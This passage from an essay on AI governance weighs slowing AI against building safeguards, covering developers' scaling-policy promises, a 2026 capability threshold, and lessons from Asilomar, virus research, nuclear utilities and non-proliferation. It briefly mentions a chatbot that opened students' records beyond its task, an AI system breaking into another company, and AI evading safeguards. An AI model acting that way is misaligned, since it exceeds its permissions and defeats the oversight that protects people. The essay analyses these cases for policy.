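He describes several ties between the AI safety movement and the companies building AI. DeepMind's first investor was a donor to the institute now called MIRI and met the company's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. A foundation close to the safety movement directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Anthropic's founders gave safety as their reason for leaving OpenAI to start a rival. For years the movement also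 invited AI companies to recruit at its conferences.

Landau-Taylor expects campaigners to make the same mistake with governments. He thinks a government that believes AI will decide the future of humanity will develop it for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. He also says campaigners for delay can't explain why going slower would lead to more care. He believes American institutions are getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years could leave the decision to less competent people. He would rather improve governments, universities and companies in general.

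Much of this is persuasive as history, but it is weaker as an estimate of how much difference the movement made, because technology companies were already investing in neural networks before OpenAI existed. It also applies much more to founding and staffing AI companies than to most of the safeguards in this debate, such as air filters in schools or screening rules for DNA orders, which don't give anyone a reason to start an AI company.

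Landau-Taylor's complaint about delay has a better answer now than when he wrote. Researchers can study deception and cheating in actual models, and Amodei would use extra time for this work, but nobody has measured how fast it reduces the danger. Landau-Taylor also saw no reason to expect human-level AI soon, a view that is hard to maintain now that AI writes most of the code at a leading developer.

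Landau-Taylor's prediction about governments looks about half right. President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that whoever wins AI wins, but his administration also got six companies to agree to outside audits. Landau-Taylor's remedy is also rather close to the safeguards-first view, since testing institutes and standards bodies are among the institutions that would need to be competent.

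### Do safeguards make people complacent?

Risk compensation means taking more risks because you feel better protected. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, and that this had cancelled out the benefit. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths and found no significant sign that drivers compensated.

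A safeguard can reduce risk even if people respond to it by being less careful. If a seat belt halves the chance of dying in a crash, drivers would have to crash twice as often to lose the whole benefit.

Climate policy is a closer comparison, because some campaigners feared that talk of adapting to a warmer world would weaken support for cutting emissions. Carrico and colleagues tested this in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015) and found little evidence of such an effect.

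The fear is greater with geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz told some of their more than 650 participants about this method, then gave all of them the chance to contribute to cutting emissions. Those told about the spraying contributed more, apparently because the idea alarmed them.

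*Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi et al., 2019) found that people worried less about climate change and were less supportive of cutting emissions when geoengineering was presented as a major solution.

Fear of complacency can also do damage even when no one becomes complacent. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), Andrews, Delton and Kline ran a game in which groups had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to other measures. The contributors didn't contribute less when the first player used geoengineering. But the players who made that decision expected them to, and so held back geoengineering when using it would have left everyone better off.

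These results apply only partly to AI. They suggest that campaigners for a slowdown have little to fear from a well-run testing institute, so long as officials don't announce that it has made AI safe. Campaigners who oppose the institute because it might make the public complacent could be making the same mistake as the players. But such experiments mostly measure people's first reactions, and attitudes could change over years of living with a safeguard that seems to work.

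They are also very weak evidence about companies. A participant in a climate experiment gains almost nothing from higher emissions, whereas a developer can earn billions from releasing a riskier model. In 2025, several developers couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they added safeguards and released the models. Moonshot's cuts were likewise part of its case for publishing the weights.

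That may be sensible rather than complacent. If a safeguard stops 90% of attempts at misuse and the company then serves three times as many people, misuse still falls by 70%. If the company serves ten times as many, misuse returns to its original level. To judge whether a safeguard has reduced the danger, a regulator would have to ask what the company would have done without it.

### Promises to hold a model back

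Safeguards could instead slow developers down if companies keep their promises to hold a model back until particular protections are ready. Amodei wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back.

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained a promise of this kind. Other developers followed, but many have left themselves more room since:

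| Date | Company | Promise or change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Would pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up |
| May 2024 | Sixteen developers | Wouldn't develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
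| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed its next level of security rules to exclude some of the most dangerous insiders, shortly before applying them |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the promise to stop on its own whatever its rivals did |

Competition explains most of these changes, as OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 clause. The clause also makes the promise weakest when a rival is behaving recklessly, which is when the public would most want a developer to keep such a promise.

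Anthropic replaced part of its old promise with regular reports on risk and a public list of safety goals. One of these goals was to outdo its paid attackers, so the list has produced some results. But Anthropic can change the goals, and missing one doesn't require it to hold back a model. The company revised the policy again in April, May and July 2026. Some revision is sensible, since the 2023 version described models that nobody had yet built, but a promise doesn't restrain a company much if the company can rewrite it before it becomes hard to keep.

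The policies also differ in how companies would respond to danger. Bengio and colleagues report that the start-up Magic listed halting development among its possible responses to a dangerous result, while the South Korean company Naver said only that it wouldn't deploy a high-risk system. Unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, few of the companies state a numerical limit on risk. Outsiders have seldom checked whether companies follow their policies, and a study of earlier voluntary promises found that companies had kept some much better than others.

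### Anthropic reaches its threshold

The November 2026 case is the most useful test so far because the threshold concerned the danger that pause campaigners fear most. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced Anthropic's wording through its filings to investors. An early filing warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic put its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, it wrote that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both November statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the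 second is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic deserves some credit for the timing of its warning. It based the warning on expected progress instead of waiting for proof, and issued it nine days before selling shares to the public, when it had an obvious reason to keep quiet. It also had a legal reason to speak, because securities law requires a company about to sell shares to disclose important risks.

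Development continued. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. It adds that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. The July version of the policy was still in force on 2 December.

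Anthropic slowed itself a little that autumn by waiting 14 days before using a new model in research. But the threshold may have had little to do with this, because Amodei presented the wait as a step towards the law he wants. Even if the threshold caused the wait, Lifland's estimate of about two weeks' delay would make it a small response to research that may be moving twice as fast.

A threshold would restrain a company more if the policy fixed the consequence in advance and someone outside the company decided when that consequence applied. This would make the policy close to a licence, and it would require testers, auditors and legal powers that governments have mostly not yet provided.

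Safeguards have had more effect on releases. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and the lost sales give it a strong reason to fix them. This is the clearest case of a missing safeguard restraining a company. But Anthropic's researchers can still use the models to build the next ones.

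## How did other dangerous technologies handle this choice?

Biologists, governments and power companies have all had to decide whether to hold back a dangerous technology or build institutions to manage it. In four well-documented cases, the order of slowing down and building safeguards varied, and so did the results. Biologists paused some genetic experiments for a few months, then resumed them under rules that lasted. The US government paused funding for certain virus research for three years, then replaced the pause with a weak review process. American utilities built a strong inspection body after a nuclear accident, without agreeing to slow down. International inspection and limits on nuclear weapons developed together over decades.

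### The biologists who stopped

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. They often put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to do this with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 another biologist telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

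In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The committee paired this request with steps toward safeguards. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the moratorium.

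About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to match the precautions to the expected danger of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed laboratories. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge also promoted biological containment, which meant working with microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One group stayed up late and had a design for a safer virus by morning. They had reason to hurry because a safer virus would let them restart their own research. A pause that ends on a fixed date doesn't give AI developers this incentive to build safeguards.

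James Watson, who helped write the 1974 request, wanted the moratorium lifted without strict categories of risk. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the last morning, four or five people voted against the final statement. NIH's new committee adopted it the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and the full guidelines followed in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

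The halt looks like a success for stopping first, but it was short partly because so much infrastructure already existed. NIH could attach conditions to its grants, and one working group proposed reusing the National Cancer Institute's safety rules for tumour viruses.

Fifteen years later, none of the feared disasters had happened. Fredrickson, who headed NIH when it issued the guidelines, refuses to count this in the conference's favour, because nobody could have known it in 1975. The absence of disasters is also poor evidence that the rules prevented anything, because by 1977 scientists had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978. The precautions may have been mostly unnecessary, but the biologists had set up rules that could be revised as the evidence changed.

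Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, told the conference that the profession couldn't regulate itself wisely without the public. The political dispute continued for years afterward in town meetings, draft laws and court cases.

The biologists had an easier problem than AI developers. They belonged to a fairly small field and depended on a few public funders. Scientists also get credit by publishing, so anyone who secretly broke the moratorium would have had to reveal the work to benefit from it. An AI developer can profit from a secret training run without disclosing how it trained the model. Commercial incentives were also only beginning to matter in biology. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in 1974, but Genentech, the company that did most to commercialise it, was founded in 1976, after Asilomar.

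### A three-year pause and three reviews

In 2012, two teams published experiments in which they made a dangerous bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Two years later, staff at a federal laboratory accidentally sent live anthrax to colleagues, and researchers at another found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. Neither lapse involved the flu experiments or caused an outbreak, but they increased public concern about laboratory safety.

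In autumn 2014, the US government paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch. NIH identified 21 affected projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. An advisory board studied the risks during the pause. It recommended extra review for the most dangerous experiments and asked the government to look for ways to cover private research too.

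The Department of Health and Human Services introduced its review process in 2017. The agency considering a grant first decides whether the work is "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. If so, it sends the proposal to a group of experts from across the department. The group advises the agency, which then decides whether to fund the work.

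GAO found weaknesses at several of these steps. The department had no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so agencies could interpret it differently. The group's advice wasn't binding, and the process didn't cover privately funded research.

In the roughly five years to September 2022, the group reviewed three proposals. Two were flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted, and both went ahead. The group approved the third with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that avoided enhancing a dangerous virus.

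The low number could mean that scientists had stopped proposing the riskiest work. But federal advisers thought that NIH referred too few projects and that private research went largely unseen, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, published by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know.

Nobody knows whether the pause made people safer, or what harm it did. For *High Risk Research* (2026), GAO asked eight experts about this kind of research. Four said it had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. Seven couldn't name any outbreak that it had definitely caused, while one believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

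In May 2025, the White House ordered a new policy, and the next month NIH suspended funding until that policy was ready. Eight years after a three-year pause to design a review process, the government was pausing again to design another. In December 2025, the department still hadn't carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations, though federal departments had adopted 49 of the 58 recommendations that GAO had made on the safety of pathogen research over the past decade.

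This should have been much easier than slowing AI. A single government paid for the research and could stop it by withholding money. Little commercial revenue depended on the work, and scientists had to describe their experiments in advance to get a grant. Even so, the review relied on the funding agency to decide which of its own projects needed scrutiny. AI developers make a similar decision when they judge whether a model has crossed one of their own safety thresholds, and they have far more to lose if they decide that it has.

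### Nuclear utilities that inspected one another

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and operators there had made a similar mistake, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island.

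Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public, and the utilities feared that another accident would destroy their industry. Before the end of the year, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says they did so on the recommendation of a panel President Carter had set up. Jack Devanney, a commentator critical of the official regulator, stresses that no law or presidential order required it.

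INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect and grade each plant. The chief executives see one another's grades at an annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. Outsiders don't see the grades, which makes staff more willing to be frank but means the public has to trust the industry.

Insurance gives this pressure a financial basis. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must contribute if a major accident at any American plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. If there were 100 equally safe reactors, the owner of one would be 99 times as likely to pay for somebody else's accident as for its own. Aashish Reddy, writing about insurance for AI, argues that this gave each operator a stake in the others' safety. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

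Peer pressure among utilities wasn't always enough. INPO, which had no power to shut a reactor, criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's two top executives soon left.

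INPO didn't slow the growth of nuclear power. The NRC held up new operating licences for nearly a year after the accident, and after 1978 it approved no new reactor for construction until 2012. Orders had started to collapse before the accident because of rising costs and weak demand. Plants under construction could still open, and INPO concentrated on how well people ran them.

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to less than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners a strong reason to keep their plants running. These figures are only indirect evidence about the risk of disasters. Meltdowns are so rare that 20 years without one wouldn't prove that the risk had fallen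 much.

The arrangement still exists. The NRC and INPO jointly produced *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), on nuclear safety. But Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join INPO. They may not share the fear that older companies learned in 1979.

AI developers would find such a club harder to run. Most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by warning another utility about a faulty valve. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a warning about a model may reveal how they built it. A scandal at one developer may also help its rivals. A law that made developers share the cost of accidents would give each a reason to help prevent accidents at the others. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout takes the nuclear system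 as his model and would extend liability to events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. That would give developers a reason to care about near misses too.

After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, the oil industry considered creating a safety body modelled on INPO. According to Claims Journal, Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the White House commission on the spill, said that any such body should add to strong federal regulation, not replace it. The industry created a safety centre the next year but put it inside its own lobby group, against the commission's advice.

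*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* considers how a visible but limited AI accident might affect public opinion. It recommends that people who want AI regulation influence the media before such an accident, perhaps with realistic fiction. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened 12 days before the Three Mile Island accident and may have affected how people understood it, but legislators can't learn from a film what to build. OpenAI's July breach was roughly the kind of accident the paper considers, and the accord that followed contained much less than INPO's system of inspections.

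Blandford and May write in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* that serious nuclear accidents can provide invaluable lessons. People can learn from an accident only if they survive it, so those who fear a permanent loss of control over AI take little comfort from the comparison with nuclear power.

### Nuclear weapons, limits and inspectors

Long before AI, governments argued about whether limits or inspection should come first. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority was controlling and inspecting everyone's nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first. The two countries didn't trust each other to complete the second step, so they took neither step, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

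In 1957, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency much more to inspect, came into force 13 years later, in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection of their nuclear material. The five that already had weapons could keep them, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

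For two decades, nuclear inspectors concentrated on the material that governments declared. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors, but after the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1992, samples from North Korea didn't match its account of how much plutonium it had made.

In 1997, the IAEA's members agreed on stronger rules, the Additional Protocol. It lets inspectors visit places a government hasn't declared, sometimes at very short notice, and test the surroundings for traces of nuclear material. More than 130 countries have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline to sign.

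In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is not the only reason the number stayed low. Many countries relied on American or Soviet protection, and building a bomb is expensive.

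The treaty also did little to restrain the United States and the Soviet Union, whose combined arsenals kept growing until the 1980s. Its main effect was to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Critics of the leading AI companies fear that a badly designed slowdown would have a similar effect, holding back newcomers more than the leaders. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty partly in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. Chinese AI developers would presumably want something in return too, and the United States currently restricts the chips they would ask for first.

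Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which they can measure. Iraq's government still hid a great deal from them. Undeclared chips would pose a similar problem for anyone inspecting AI developers.

### AI beside the four cases

| Case | Who had to cooperate | Money at stake | Visibility | Did an accident come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small scientific field | Little at first | High, because scientists published | No |
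| Virus research | One government as funder | Little | High for public grants, low for private work | Laboratory lapses, but no outbreak |
| INPO | Dozens of utilities | Large, but with little direct competition | High, at licensed plants | Yes, a partial meltdown |
| Non-proliferation | Nearly every country | Civilian power and military advantage | High for declared sites, low for secret ones | The United States had used the bomb in war |
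| Frontier AI | A few leading companies and at least two governments | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year, in direct competition | High for big data centres, low for research | Yes, but a small one |

Fewer companies would have to agree on AI than utilities did in 1979, at least until the methods spread, so the number of developers isn't what makes an agreement hard. AI compares worst on money, because none of the other groups could have taken so much revenue from a direct rival by breaking an agreement. Nuclear weapons involved equally high stakes of a different kind, and a useful inspection system for them took decades and two embarrassing failures to develop.

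### Oversight without the industry's permission

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, Anna August (2026) looks to the past for a form of oversight that doesn't depend on the industry's permission. August, an AI auditor, describes a university chatbot that was supposed to answer questions on topics like the academic calendar but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault, but nobody made an official record of it because no rule required one.

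August argues that a pause is unlikely because no company or country can risk stopping first. It instead proposes three legal requirements, none of which would oblige developers to slow down. Developers would have to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed deadline, and give independent auditors access to their testing environments as well as their finished products.

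The near miss with the stuck valve in Ohio is a strong argument for the second requirement, because the same mistake wrecked a reactor at another plant. August writes that OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned of the July breach. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, so whoever receives the reports will need enough staff to find the few that matter.

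The virus reviews suggest where such a law could fail. They depended on a phrase that nobody had defined, and AI laws already have a similar problem. California officials decided that the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A reporting law should cover an AI system breaking into another company, so that threshold is in the wrong place. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but European rules don't require an independent investigation.

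GAO judges oversight by five things: the ability to carry out reviews, openness, technical expertise, independence and the power to enforce. August's proposals would do most for openness and independence, and less for enforcement. An auditor who finds a dangerous model needs somebody who can stop it. At Peach Bottom, INPO had the NRC's enforcement power to back it up. An AI regulator with the same power could delay a release, so August's system would probably have to slow a developer occasionally to work.

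Berg postponed his experiment before anyone else had agreed to, and other biologists followed three years later, so it isn't always true that nobody can be the first to stop. But an AI company that stopped could lose its customers and its lead, whereas Berg risked some scientific credit.

### The cases with nothing to write about

The four cases show that scientists can voluntarily halt promising work, that a pause can lead to lasting rules, and that companies can build a demanding inspection system without being legally required to. They also show that a pause can last for years and produce very little. They can't show how often any of these happens.

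This comparison probably makes institutions look easier to create than they are, because those that were proposed but never built are less likely to appear in it. INPO has records, employees and performance figures to study, but an industry that discussed a similar body and then dropped the idea may have left only a few forgotten letters. The Baruch Plan is an exception because historians have studied the atomic bomb so closely. Grace's list of technologies that people held back has a similar bias, since it leaves out those that people tried and failed to slow.

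A fair estimate would need a list made before anyone knew the results, such as every technology that a national academy of science had called dangerous in a given period. Researchers could then count how often people slowed the technology, how often they built safeguards, and how often they did neither. They would still have to work out what would have happened otherwise, which is harder. Recombinant DNA might have been harmless without any rules, and some countries would never have built a nuclear bomb anyway.

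All four cases also concern dangers that come from people or from nature. A government can deceive an inspector, and a virus can escape from a careless laboratory, but uranium can't detect that it is being tested. These histories are fairly useful for judging whether rivals can cooperate and what inspectors need, but they offer very little evidence on whether a safeguard would hold against an AI system trying to get around it.
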